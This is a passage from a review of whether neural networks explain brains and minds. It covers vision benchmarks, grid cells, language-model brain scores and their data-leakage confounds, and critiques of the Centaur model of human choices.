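Tal Golan, Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues argued in another commentary that neural networks are a language for expressing hypotheses rather than a single hypothesis, so if one network fails, a better one may succeed. After the texture bias was discovered, for example, researchers developed training methods that reduce it. Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, also called for better data and learning algorithms. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) valued networks as a general framework in which psychologists can study individual effects and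 the larger system together.

Bowers and colleagues replied that they had never proposed giving up on networks. They said DiCarlo's group had not addressed the main problem, that a network's score may come from features that merely accompany the ones the brain uses. They acknowledged some successes in controlled experiments. For example, networks trained without labels misjudge how glossy a surface is in some of the same ways people do.

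A network can be the best available model and still use the wrong algorithm, so the reply from DiCarlo's group doesn't support the claim about mechanisms. Golan's group is right that the listed failures count only against the networks that researchers tested, and a newer network does much better on one of them. In 2023 Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues at Google reported that a network with 22 billion weights chose shape over texture 87% of the time, compared with 96% for people. Most earlier networks did so only 20% to 30% of the time. The newer network's choices are much closer to people's, but they don't show whether it represents shape as people do.

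### Pictures designed to expose a model

Because a network responds to any picture, researchers can search for the pictures most likely to prove it wrong. In 2020 Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte did this to compare networks that recognise handwritten digits. All the networks were very accurate on ordinary digits, so testing them on those could not separate them. The researchers made *controversial stimuli* by adjusting the pixels of an image until one network confidently classified it as, say, a 3 and another as a 7. A person's judgement of the image could then match at most one of the two.

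The network that best matched people's judgments had learned what each digit looks like, rather than only how to tell the digits apart. No network reached the noise ceiling in predicting these judgments. Predicting them was a far more severe test than classifying ordinary digits accurately.

*Metamers* are physically different stimuli that a system cannot tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that look the same yellow to a person. In 2023, Jenelle Feather and colleagues used them to test whether networks ignore the same differences as people. They adjusted noise until a chosen layer of a network responded to it almost exactly as it did to a natural picture or sound. If the network ignored the same differences as people, people should have recognised the adjusted noise as the same thing as the original. But people could not recognise metamers made from the late layers of many networks.

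Other networks often failed to recognise a network's metamers too, which suggests that each network had learned to ignore things the task did not require it to ignore. Training networks to resist adversarial images made their metamers easier for people to recognise. However, how well a network predicted brain activity was a poor guide to whether people could recognise its metamers, so the usual benchmarks had not detected this difference.

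A 2019 experiment by Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and DiCarlo supported the models. They fitted an encoding model to recordings from V4 in monkeys, then used it to design images that should make a chosen group of neurons fire as strongly as possible. The images looked like abstract textures, unlike anything in the data used to fit the model. When the monkeys saw them, the chosen neurons typically fired about 40% more than they had for any of the natural images. The researchers also had some success exciting one group of neurons while keeping its neighbours quiet.

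The model could easily have failed this test, because an accidental link between features in photographs would probably not have held in such strange images. The result is good evidence that the model captured much of what these neurons respond to. It is weaker evidence about how the brain generates those responses, since any other procedure that gave the same predictions would have produced the same images. The test also concerned individual sites in a middle stage of vision, so its result doesn't conflict with Feather's finding about the late layers of networks.

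### Whether better networks still predict the brain better

Yamins found that networks that were better at recognising objects were also better at predicting neural activity, and the hope that engineering would explain biology depended on this finding. According to Linsley and colleagues, that relationship has reversed. On Brain-Score, the best predictions of IT activity improved until networks reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition. At that point the predictions accounted for roughly half of the variation in the neurons' responses, and more accurate networks have predicted those responses less well.

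They found the same reversal in separate recordings of how strongly IT neurons responded to different parts of a picture. They tested hundreds of networks, 111 of which were about as accurate as people. EVA-02, a 2023 network with superhuman accuracy, predicted the neurons only about as well as MobileNetV3, a small network from 2019.

Linsley and colleagues suspect that the most accurate networks use features that people don't. They asked people to highlight the parts of a picture that identify the object, and compared these with the pixels that most affected each network's answer. The overlap dropped sharply in the most accurate networks, some of which relied on backgrounds or even watermarks. When the researchers trained networks to use the parts that people had highlighted, the networks also predicted IT activity better. This suggests that the features a network uses affect its scores,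 even if those features cannot be identified from the scores.

Gokce and colleagues studied a larger collection of networks and recordings and found no decline. More accurate networks still tended to score higher, but the gains became very small. Training networks directly on brain recordings also had little effect. In one network, the average score rose from 0.529 to 0.535, while accuracy fell from 78.3% to 76.9%. The two groups disagree about a decline, possibly because they used different recordings and different sets of networks, but neither found that greater accuracy still brings large improvements.

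With little training, CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the visual system, scored well above transformers, which were not designed that way. With more training the gap narrowed, and transformers could overtake it. If networks with such different structures end up with similar scores, the score is poor evidence that any of them has the brain's structure. Gokce and colleagues caution that better prediction alone does not establish a shared mechanism.

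Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026), in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, had the same problem when they compared 47 networks with brain scans of ten people watching short videos. In most visual areas, several networks with very different designs and training practically tied for the best score. In encoding models, the best networks predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain did, so by this measure they had no room to improve.

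Höfling and colleagues therefore added a stricter requirement. Activity in one person's V4, for example, resembles activity in another person's visual areas to varying degrees. This profile of similarities is very stable from person to person, so a layer that really corresponds to V4 should have the same profile. Many of the top networks did not reproduce the profiles, and networks that had tied on the usual scores now differed widely. They conclude that those scores may be enough to choose a tool for predicting brain activity, but that claims about a shared algorithm need stronger evidence.

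A network trained on brain recordings from the start can be an excellent tool of this kind. *From Prediction to Understanding* (Serre and Pavlick, 2025) describes one trained on the activity of neurons in the visual cortex of mice. It predicts responses in new animals and to new kinds of stimuli, and it contains information about the neurons' types and connections. But it has not revealed how the circuits of the cortex compute those responses.

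### Grid cells in networks that navigate

Other comparisons depend on finding one distinctive pattern in a network rather than a high average score. The best-known case involves *grid cells*, which May-Britt Moser, Edvard Moser and colleagues described in rats in 2005. Each grid cell fires when the animal reaches any of the many points that form a regular triangular lattice across the floor. Grid cells probably help an animal work out where it is from its own speed and direction, a skill called *path integration*.

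In 2018 Christopher Cueva and Xue-Xin Wei, and separately a team at DeepMind, reported that networks trained to do path integration had developed grid-like units. In 2019 Ben Sorscher and colleagues reported networks that produced clear triangular lattices. Many readers concluded that brains have grid cells because grid cells are a good solution to navigation. A lattice is so unlikely to appear by chance that the match looked much more persuasive than a correlation.

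Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete challenged the idea that learning to navigate is enough to make a network develop grid cells in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022). Of the more than 11,000 networks they trained with different settings, nearly 90% learned path integration, but only about 10% of those developed even one unit resembling a grid cell.

Whether a network developed lattices depended mostly on the form of the output it had to produce. Networks that output their position as coordinates did not develop them. Lattices appeared only when networks had to reproduce the activity of simulated *place cells*, neurons that each fire in one particular place, and only if the researchers gave these cells an unusual activity profile. The activity had to peak at the centre of the place and dip below its normal level in a ring around it. Schaeffer and colleagues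 argued that real place cells have no such ring. The spacing of the lattice also depended on the width the researchers had chosen for this profile. On this account, researchers who already knew about grid cells had found the settings that would produce them.

Sorscher, Yamins and colleagues replied later in 2022 that they had already explained mathematically when grid cells should appear. A ring of reduced activity makes the network favour waves of one particular spacing across the floor. If the activity of its units also cannot be negative, like a neuron's firing rate, the best solution combines three such waves at 60° to one another, which gives a triangular lattice. They argued that a fairly broad range of settings meets these conditions, and that their theory predicted most of the failures. The 10% figure is also a poor measure of how fragile the result is, because it depends on which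 settings Schaeffer and colleagues chose to try.

The reply improves on a surprising match by offering a theory that researchers can test. But it is also a concession that path integration alone does not produce grid cells. The theory explains the brain's grid cells only if the brain meets the theory's conditions, which experiments on the networks cannot establish. Rat pups do have working place cells a few days before they have regular grid cells, which fits the idea that place cells influence how grid cells develop. Neuroscientists would still need to find something in the rat's brain that plays the role of the ring.

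## Comparing language models with brain recordings

Neuroscientists have applied the methods Yamins used to study vision to the study of language. They give the same sentences to a language model and to people, then fit an encoding model. The language model's *brain score* is how well the encoding model predicts people's brain responses to new sentences, usually relative to the noise ceiling.

### The 2021 study

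Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, compared 43 models with three existing sets of recordings:

- **Passages.** Ten people read up to 627 sentences in short passages, one sentence at a time, during functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood flow in the brain.
- **Single sentences.** Five people read 52 sentences, one word at a time, while electrodes recorded electrical activity directly from their brains.
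- **Stories.** Five people listened to eight stories during fMRI.

The researchers looked only at the *language network*, a set of areas, mainly on the left side of the brain, that respond more to sentences than to strings of made-up words.

GPT2-XL, a 2019 language model with 1.5 billion weights, was the best model overall. It scored close to 100% of the noise ceiling on the passages and the single sentences, and 32% on the stories. Earlier models had typically accounted for at most 30% to 50% of the predictable activity. An untrained copy of GPT2-XL with random weights averaged about 51% across the three datasets.

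Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to have higher brain scores, with a correlation of 0.44. Better performance on other language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, was not associated with higher scores. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as evidence that "predictive processing fundamentally shapes the language comprehension mechanisms in the human brain".

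They drew two conclusions that need different evidence. The first is that the brain's language system, like GPT2-XL, is optimised to predict words. This concerns what the system is for, which is Marr's top level. The second is that some language models are "beginning to approximate the brain's mechanisms for processing language". This is the first step of the fallacy, as were the similar claims about vision.

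Schrimpf and colleagues also qualify their claims, calling any single model "surely oversimplified and ultimately wrong" and describing the shared goal of prediction as an intriguing possibility. They used existing models, so they could not change the training task while keeping everything else the same. Engineers had also spent years choosing designs that predict words well, which makes it hard to separate the effect of a model's design from that of its task.

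The noise ceiling for the passages was also low, at a correlation of 0.32, compared with 0.82 for some recordings from monkeys' IT neurons. A model could therefore get a perfect score on the passages by accounting for only about a tenth of the variation in the recordings (0.32² ≈ 0.10), and quite different models could all do that.

### How neighbouring sentences leak into the test

Schrimpf and colleagues decided at random which sentences to use for fitting their encoding models and which for testing, so sentences from the same passage could end up on both sides. Suppose that a small patch of the brain responds like this to two passages, and that the third sentence of each is in the test set:

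| Passage | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Sentence 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beekeeping | 0.8 | 0.9 | ? | 1.0 |
| Skiing | −0.6 | −0.5 | ? | −0.7 |

Averaging the numbers for the other sentences in each passage gives 0.9 and −0.6, which are good guesses for the missing numbers. The fMRI signal changes slowly, so responses to neighbouring sentences tend to be similar whatever the sentences mean. A model could therefore make these guesses using only which passage each sentence came from. If researchers hold out the whole skiing passage, this information doesn't help the model predict the responses to it.

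In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) built a model that gave each passage its own code and made the codes of neighbouring sentences similar, but contained no information about the words. When sentences were randomly assigned to training and test sets, this model predicted brain activity better than GPT2-XL. It also accounted for most of what GPT2-XL could explain, 82% in one of the two experiments with passages and 63% in the other.

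In *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, several of the same researchers then tested 45 models on all three sets of recordings (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026). GPT2-XL's scores fell when they held out whole passages, sentences or stories, and on the stories it could predict almost nothing. On the passages, its early and late layers had scored best with random assignment, but its middle layers scored best when whole passages were held out.

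The correlation with next-word prediction also disappeared without two older models that give each word a fixed list of numbers, called a *static embedding*. These models represent "mouse" identically whether it means a rodent or a computer accessory. They were poor at predicting both the next word and brain activity, which was enough to create a correlation across the whole group. Among the other 34 models, better word prediction did not reliably go with a higher brain score.

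In 2021, GPT-style models had also scored higher than models such as BERT, which use the words on both sides of a gap to fill it in. This advantage depended partly on how researchers summarised a model's activity for each sentence. GPT-style models did significantly better in 51% of the comparisons on the passages when researchers used only the activity at the final full stop, but in fewer than 10% when they averaged or added up the activity for all the words. A GPT-style model has processed the whole sentence only when it reaches the full stop, while BERT can use the whole sentence at every word.

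### Length, position and single words

Holding out whole passages prevents leakage between training and test data, but a model can still score well by capturing simple features of the text. Feghhi and colleagues found that a sentence's length and its position in the passage accounted for at least 98% of the variation in brain recordings that the untrained GPT2-XL explained. GPT2-XL encodes the position of each word even with random weights, and adding up its activity over a sentence produces larger totals for longer sentences. The untrained model's score is therefore no longer good evidence that the transformer design resembles the brain.

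For the trained model, they started with these two features and added more complex ones. The table shows the share of the variation explained by GPT2-XL that each combination also explained in the two experiments with passages.

| Features | First experiment | Second experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentence length and position | 39% | 61% |
| + static word embeddings | 81% | 90% |
| + different senses of each word | 86% | 93% |
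| + sentence structure | 90% | 98% |

The static embeddings made some use of context, because the researchers had first replaced pronouns with the words they referred to. But a version without this replacement accounted for about as much of GPT2-XL's match with the brain. Most of the match on these passages therefore did not require the model to combine words into a sentence, the ability that most distinguishes it from a list of word meanings.

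The controls do not settle which features the brain is responding to, because two sets of features can predict the same activity. In the experiment with single sentences, word position accounted for more than 80% of what GPT2-XL explained. But activity at many of the electrodes rises over a sentence as the reader builds up its meaning. Word position could therefore predict the activity because it tracks this part of comprehension, and Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether it does.

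The small data sets may also have put GPT2-XL at a disadvantage. Each of its layers has 1,600 units, but the smaller of the two experiments with passages had only 243 sentences, so the regression may have fitted noise despite the penalty on large weights.

### Whether the criticism applies to other studies

In *Open reviews* (2025), the neuroscientist Samuel Nastase reviewed an earlier version of Hadidi and colleagues' paper, then called *Illusions of alignment*. He called its criticism of random assignment "unequivocally correct", but worried that readers would use it to dismiss the whole field. Many groups had already held out continuous stretches of speech or entire stories. He also noted that Charlotte Caucheteux and Jean-Rémi King had found the correlation between word prediction and brain scores in 2022, in fMRI data from 100 people and magnetic recordings from 95.

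Nastase also questioned the choice of brain areas. Researchers identify the language network by its consistently high activity during sentences, but an encoding model needs activity that varies from one sentence to another. Other areas might therefore show a larger advantage for language models over simple features.

The published version is more cautious. Hadidi and colleagues reviewed 28 studies that used other recordings and found random assignment in only one. They limit their conclusions to the three sets of recordings from 2021. They describe the evidence elsewhere for a link between word prediction and brain scores as mixed but leaning positive. The 2021 result has largely failed on its own data, but the general pattern it reported may well be real.

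### Predicting words or learning useful features

Suppose the correlation is real. It still might not mean that the brain is optimised to predict words. Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, made this argument with recordings that avoided the leak. Five people had each listened to about five hours of stories during fMRI, plus separate stories for testing. The researchers took 97 sets of internal features from various language systems and compared how well each set predicted brain activity with three other measures:

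| Measure | Correlation with predicting brain activity |
| --- | --- |
| Predicting the next word | 0.85 |
| Predicting the other 96 sets of features | 0.86 |
| Predicting the features of an English-to-German translation system | 0.78 |

Nobody in the experiment spoke fluent German, but applying the 2021 study's reasoning to the last row would suggest that the brain processes English in order to translate it into German. Antonello and Huth propose that word prediction is one of many tasks that make a network learn generally useful features of language, such as parts of speech and topics. These features help predict brain activity whatever the brain's goal is.

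Another analysis compared layers within GPT-2 Small, which has 12. The last layer is the best at predicting the next word, so if the brain represents similar predictions, this layer should explain some brain activity that the others cannot. But it explained nothing beyond what the ninth layer did.

This second argument is weaker. The last layer computes its prediction from the ninth layer's activity, so the ninth layer already contains much of the information needed to predict the next word. The last layer also has to turn that information into scores for particular tokens, which a brain doesn't need to do. People might predict meanings rather than exact words. Antonello and Huth find this idea plausible, but object that it is too vague to test unless its supporters specify what it rules out.

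A more direct test is whether the brain contains information about a word before the person hears it. Ariel Goldstein and colleagues reported in 2022 that it does. Antonello and Huth reply that a representation of the words so far would contain some of this information anyway. The words "better late than" usually come before "never", so brain activity that represents only those three words would still help to predict the fourth.

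Antonello and Huth do not count their results as evidence against prediction in the brain, and there is other evidence for prediction that doesn't depend on encoding models. According to the review *Linguistics and human brain*, a word's surprisal reliably predicts the size of the N400, an electrical brain response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after the word appears. But as with reading times, surprisal calculated from simple counts of word sequences is enough to produce this result, so we can learn little from it about how people compute their expectations.

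### How much word order matters

"The girl fed the lamb" and "the lamb fed the girl" contain the same words. To understand either sentence, a person has to work out who did what to whom, and a theory of language comprehension has to explain how people do this. If brain scores reflected this process, scrambling the words in a sentence should lower the scores substantially.

*Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity* (Kauf, Tuckute and colleagues, 2024) tested this with the recordings from the passages. The researchers gave GPT2-XL altered versions of the sentences people had read. One original sentence was "it is in every beekeeper's interest to conserve local plants that produce pollen". They reversed or scrambled the words, kept only the nouns, kept only function words such as "in" and "that", or replaced the sentence with a paraphrase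 or an unrelated sentence. They tested how well GPT2-XL's activity for each version predicted the brain's response to the original.

The score depended mostly on the meanings of the content words, such as "beekeeper" and "pollen", and much less on word order and function words. A network that used little more than a list of the content words could therefore get about the same score as one that computed how they fit together.

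This might partly reflect how the brain processes language rather than a defect in the model. Kauf and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the language network is as active for mildly scrambled sentences as for normal ones, as long as words that belong together stay close to each other. People can also often recover a sentence's intended meaning when its words are in the wrong order.

Kauf and colleagues also assigned sentences to the test set at random, so sentences from the same passage could appear in both the training and test sets. A scrambled sentence about bees still has the words that link it to the rest of its passage, which may have made content words look more important than they are. When Hadidi and colleagues held out whole passages, sentence length and position accounted for about 55% of what static word embeddings explained and over 80% of what sentence structure explained.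 They concluded that this data set is poorly suited to separating the two.

*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) reports similar limits. As people listened to stories in Mandarin, English and French, transformers predicted their brain activity well beyond the usual language areas. But the layers that best predicted brain activity were not those a prediction-based account would favour, because surprisal followed a different pattern across layers. The researchers suggest that the match may mainly reflect stable similarities in how models and brains represent word meanings.

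### Whether larger models match better

Since 2021, language models have become far larger and more capable. In 2023, Richard Antonello and colleagues tested models with up to 30 billion weights on fMRI recordings of people listening to stories and found that brain scores rose steadily with model size. *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language* reports the same trend in electrical recordings from inside the skull.

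This looks like the opposite of the reading-time results, where larger models' predictions fitted people less well. Those results used surprisal, which normally comes from a language model's final predictions, whereas an encoding model can use thousands of the language model's internal features. A language model can therefore predict words better than people do and still contain features that fit brain recordings.

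Larger models also give the regression more features: a layer of GPT-2 Small has 768 units, while a layer of GPT-2 XL has 1,600. *From Language to Cognition* (2025) found that model size no longer reliably predicted brain scores once the researchers controlled for the number of features. The link between word prediction and brain scores also weakened when models became better than people at predicting words. If brains and models were both simply optimised for prediction, the link would have no obvious reason to weaken at that point, though human memory and experience limit how well any brain can predict.

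The same study used more recordings than earlier studies and found that no model reached the noise ceiling overall. The nearly perfect scores of 2021 therefore did not mean that models accounted for everything the language network does.

The number of dimensions in a model's representations cannot explain the whole match between models and brains. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* found that the representations still correlated with fMRI responses after the researchers reduced the number of dimensions and used other measures of similarity. The correlations were also specific to models trained on human language, so something the models learn from language contributes to the match.

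Researchers can also learn from the brain activity that models fail to predict. *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* used a language model to help find common themes in the parts of stories where GPT2-XL predicted brain responses poorly. The two main themes were social and emotional understanding, and physical common sense. After the researchers fine-tuned GPT2-XL on material about these themes, it predicted brain responses better. This makes it more likely that the model had a real gap in these areas, since fine-tuning would probably not have helped if the pattern in the errors were due to chance.

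### Models trained on as much text as a child hears

van der Velde (2022), in *Towards a neural architecture of language*, raised a different objection to the 2021 study. GPT models train on more sentences than anyone encounters in a lifetime, so van der Velde argues that their mechanisms must differ fundamentally from the brain's, even if the results are the same. A person could travel 1,000 miles by bicycle in days or by racing car in hours, and the difference in time would be a clue that the vehicles work differently.

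Evolution might have prepared people in ways that make up for their limited experience. But van der Velde replies that a model trained on English text learns English, while a child is born ready to learn any language.

For *Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language* (2024), Hosseini, Schrimpf and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2 on different amounts of text. A version trained on 100 million words, about as many as a child encounters, predicted brain responses to passages about as well as models trained on far more.

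Hadidi and colleagues object that this study also assigned sentences at random. They tested a model that had no training on text and used only information about where each passage began and ended. Under those conditions, it did about as well as a fully trained GPT2-XL. A high score on this test therefore can't establish that the amount of text a child encounters is enough to make a model resemble the brain. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment with whole passages held out.

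The amount of training is also better evidence about how a system learns than about how it works afterwards. Two pupils could learn the same method of long division, one after ten examples and the other after a thousand.

### Choosing sentences that raise or lower activity

The best experimental support for these models comes from a 2024 study by Greta Tuckute and colleagues, who used one of them to choose test sentences. They first recorded five people's brain responses to 1,000 six-word sentences. They then used GPT2-XL's internal activity to predict how strongly the language network would respond to a sentence, and searched about 1.8 million other sentences for those predicted to produce the strongest and weakest responses.

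The chosen sentences raised and lowered brain activity in new people as predicted. Slightly odd sentences, such as "Turin loves me not, nor will", tended to produce strong responses, while ordinary ones, such as "We were sitting on the couch", produced weak ones.

The objections to the 2021 study are weak here. Each sentence was presented on its own, so the model could not use neighbouring sentences or the position in a passage. All the sentences had the same number of words, and the people in the final test had provided none of the data used to fit the model. If GPT2-XL's match with the brain had come only from such confounds, the chosen sentences should not have had the predicted effect.

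However, the model had to predict only one number per sentence, the average activity of the brain's whole language network. Tuckute and colleagues found that this number depended strongly on how surprising and how well formed the sentence was. A much simpler program measuring only these two properties might have chosen many of the same sentences. The experiment therefore supports using GPT2-XL to predict when the language network will be highly active, but it reveals little about what the network is doing.

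A researcher can use such a tool without knowing whether it shares an algorithm with the brain. Höfling and colleagues made this distinction for vision, and Hadidi and colleagues' comparison of models is a good reason to apply it to language. In that comparison, *recurrent* networks, which process one word at a time and update a running summary, had brain scores similar to those of transformers, which use attention to access each earlier word directly. If the brain does only one of these things, we cannot tell which from a high score.

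Schrimpf and colleagues suggested recording people's brain responses to sentences chosen because the models disagree about them, which might help distinguish between the models. These sentences would serve the same purpose as Golan and colleagues' "controversial" images of digits.

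## Centaur: a language model trained on human choices

Da Pelo and colleagues defined the ascription fallacy in a critique of Centaur. Centaur's developers compared it with people on choices, response times and brain activity, and critics have since tested it in several other ways. We can therefore use this one model to examine each step of the inference, from similar behaviour to similar computation to an explanation of the human mind.

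### How Centaur learned to predict people

Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced Centaur in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, published in *Nature* in 2025. They first assembled Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 people made about 10.7 million choices. They turned each person's session into a text containing the instructions, followed by a description of every trial. A text from one experiment describes two slot machines, B and C, then records that the person pressed C and lost 8 points, pressed B and got nothing, and so on.

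They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta language model with 70 billion weights, to predict the choices in these texts. They kept the original weights fixed and trained additional ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number. Only the tokens that recorded a person's choice counted towards the training error, so the model learned to predict what people did rather than the wording of the instructions.

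Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. They compared it with the original Llama and with cognitive models that were each designed for one kind of task. They also tested it on experiments that were not in Psych-101. The table shows the average negative log-likelihoods, where lower is better.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
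| New people in the training experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A slot-machine task with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

A score of 0.44 means Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to the option the person chose, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialised models. Centaur beat the specialised model in all but one of the experiments that had such a model.

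Some of the specialised models Centaur was compared with were weak. As Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, psychologists usually fit such models to each person separately, but Binz and colleagues used the same settings for everyone, whereas Centaur could pick up a person's habits from the earlier choices in the text. The supplement to *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* also shows that in six kinds of experiment, including one on remembering digits, the specialised model was only a table of how likely people are to give each response, given the correct one. Centaur outperformed this table on the digit task, but that does not show that it outperforms a theory of memory.

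### The two-step task

The "familiar task with a new story" is the two-step task, which Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011. Much of the argument about Centaur concerns this task. In the usual version, a person looks for treasure on two planets:

1. The person chooses one of two spaceships. Ship A flies to the red planet 70% of the time and to the blue planet otherwise. For ship B, the odds are reversed.
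2. On the planet, the person chooses one of two aliens, who hands over either treasure or junk. Each alien's chance of giving treasure changes slowly during the session.

Psychologists use the task to separate two ways of learning. A *model-free* learner repeats whatever led to a reward. A *model-based* learner works out where each ship is likely to go and how good the aliens there are. ("Model" here means the learner's knowledge of how the game works.) Their choices differ most clearly after a lucky accident. Suppose a person takes ship A, ends up on the blue planet against the odds, and gets treasure.

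Suppose every option starts with a value of 0.5 and each reward moves a value 40% of the way towards 1. The model-free learner raises ship A's value to 0.7. The model-based learner instead raises the blue planet's value to 0.7 and recalculates both ships' values. Ship A is now worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.56, and ship B is worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.64.

| Ship | Model-free value | Model-based value |
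| --- | --- | --- |
| A, usually flies to red | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| B, usually flies to blue | 0.50 | 0.64 |

The model-free learner therefore takes ship A again, while the model-based learner switches to ship B. People's choices usually suggest a mixture of the two, so the specialised model calculates both values and combines them.

Psych-101 contained the spaceship version of the experiment. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on a version in which people travelled by magic carpet instead. Centaur scored 0.51 and the specialised model scored 0.61, where lower is better and guessing would score 0.693. The specialised model was at a disadvantage because its settings came from people who had played the spaceship version. Da Pelo and colleagues report that a similar model scores 0.588 when researchers fit it to some of the carpet players and test it on others, which is closer to Centaur's score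 but still worse.

Binz and colleagues also let Centaur play the spaceship game by itself. Some of its sessions looked model-free, some model-based and some mixed, much as people's do. This is a closer match than a similar average score would be, but researchers calculate how model-based a session is from the choices alone, so Centaur could produce the same range without calculating the value of a ship.

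Da Pelo and colleagues, who rate Centaur at 0.42 out of 1 on Lieto's Minimal Cognitive Grid, go further and argue that it has neither kind of learning. Their reasons are that its weights don't change during the game and that it has no explicit component for combining the odds with the planets' values. This doesn't settle the matter either, because training can produce an algorithm that nobody built in, as it did with the Clock algorithm in Nanda and colleagues' network. To find out whether Centaur combines the odds with the values, researchers would have to look inside it, which Binz and colleagues left for future work.

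### Response times and brain activity

People take longer over choices they are less sure about. According to Hick's law, response time rises linearly with the *entropy* of the choice, a measure of uncertainty. Two equally likely options have an entropy of 0.69, while options with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.33. Binz and colleagues calculated the entropy of Centaur's predictions and used it to predict nearly 4 million human response times. The regression accounted for 87% of the variation, compared with 75% using Llama and 77% using the specialised models.

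Da Pelo and colleagues rightly object that entropy only summarises the choice probabilities, so it contains no further information about how Centaur works. If Hick's law holds, any model that predicts choices accurately should also predict response times fairly well, whatever algorithm it uses. The response times therefore add little to the evidence from the choices.

Binz and colleagues compared Centaur with the brain using scans of 94 people playing the two-step game. They fitted a separate encoding model for each person and brain region. Centaur's internal activity predicted the scans better than Llama's at every layer they compared, and its highest correlation was about 0.37. They also used Tuckute and colleagues' recordings of people reading six-word sentences, mainly to check that fine-tuning had not made Llama worse at predicting brain activity. Fine-tuning raised the correlation by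 0.007 on average, and the gain was not significant in any single layer.

In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) suggest a simpler reason for the better match on the two-step game. Both the brain and Centaur have to register what happens in the game, so their activity should correlate even if they process those events differently. Centaur also predicts people's choices better than Llama does, so its activity probably contains more of the information about the coming choice that is also present in the player's brain.

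### What the developers claimed

Orr and colleagues report that the 2024 preprint presented Centaur as the first true unified model of human cognition, and that the *Nature* version softened this claim. The published paper still calls Centaur "a foundation model of human cognition", but says that a model that predicts behaviour in many settings is a first step towards a unified theory. Its last sentence leaves the task of turning Centaur into such a theory to future research.

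The supplement makes the bolder claim that Centaur is the first model to meet most of the criteria for a unified theory of the mind that the cognitive scientist Allen Newell published in 1990. It lists Centaur as meeting nine of the twelve. It counts Centaur as operating in real time because Centaur takes about 30 minutes to simulate a session of the two-step task, and a person takes about 20. Orr and colleagues object that Centaur's speed depends on the computer it runs on, and that the model doesn't specify how long any mental step should take. The supplement also counts Centaur as "realizable within the brain" because its activity predicts brain activity. But an encoding model can predict brain activity even if the brain can't run anything like Centaur.

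Apart from such passages, the *Nature* paper is mostly careful. It doesn't state outright that Centaur computes as people do. It suggests that researchers could study Centaur's internal workings to generate hypotheses about people, then test them in new experiments. This use is legitimate whether or not Centaur's algorithm is the same as ours.

One part of the paper makes good use of Centaur without taking either step of the fallacy. In an earlier experiment, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. Binz and colleagues gave records of these choices to another language model, DeepSeek-R1, and prompted it to explain them. Its explanation was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert's rating to break ties.

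Binz and colleagues wrote this rule as a small program and scored it on the Akaike information criterion, a measure of misfit that penalises extra parameters. Lower scores are better, and the program scored 181.7 to Centaur's 72.5. They then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the program did not. In every case, people had chosen the product that had fewer positive ratings but was backed by a more reliable expert. Replacing the strict rule with a weighted average of the two considerations improved the program's score to 71.7.

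The resulting explanation is a short formula that anyone can read and test. The researchers used Centaur only to find the choices they had not yet explained, and it could serve that purpose whatever its algorithm was.

### Behaviour without human limits

Jeffrey Bowers, the psychologist whose criticisms of vision networks appear earlier in this report, tested Centaur with colleagues soon after its release. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025) argue that Centaur lacks the most basic limits of human cognition and so behaves implausibly when the experiment changes. According to a news report quoted in ArnoldIT's *The Human Mind in Software It Is Alive* (2025), Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people commonly remember about seven. O'Grady (2025), writing in *Science*, also mentions superhuman reaction times.

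Some of the texts in Psych-101 include reaction times. A text might say, for instance, that a person pressed X in 381 milliseconds. Centaur only produces text, so it can write a "reaction time" in the same place, but nothing connects that number to how much processing Centaur did.

The digit test is more informative. Psych-101 includes an experiment on remembering digits, so Centaur had learned to predict people's answers to lists of the lengths psychologists normally use. The test used much longer lists. A system with human short-term memory would have failed on these, but a transformer can use attention to look up any earlier digit in its text. Centaur's success is strong evidence that it does not share our algorithm for remembering digits. It is weaker evidence about tasks that need little memory, such as choosing between two lotteries whose odds are on the screen.

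Unified theories such as ACT-R and Soar, which specify the mind's memory stores and processing steps, rule out some behaviour. For example, neither allows memories to become easier to recall as time passes. Orr and colleagues argue that if people's memories had worked that way, the same training would have produced a Centaur that predicted this just as well. They conclude that Centaur is on a path towards a unified model of behaviour "sans cognition".

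They did not prove this by training a model on impossible data, but it is very plausible. Roberts and Pashler made the same complaint about good fits long ago, and we can't tell from Centaur's success which results it could not have fitted. Binz and colleagues also left ACT-R and Soar out of their comparison, so we don't know how well Centaur predicts choices compared with the theories it was supposed to move beyond.

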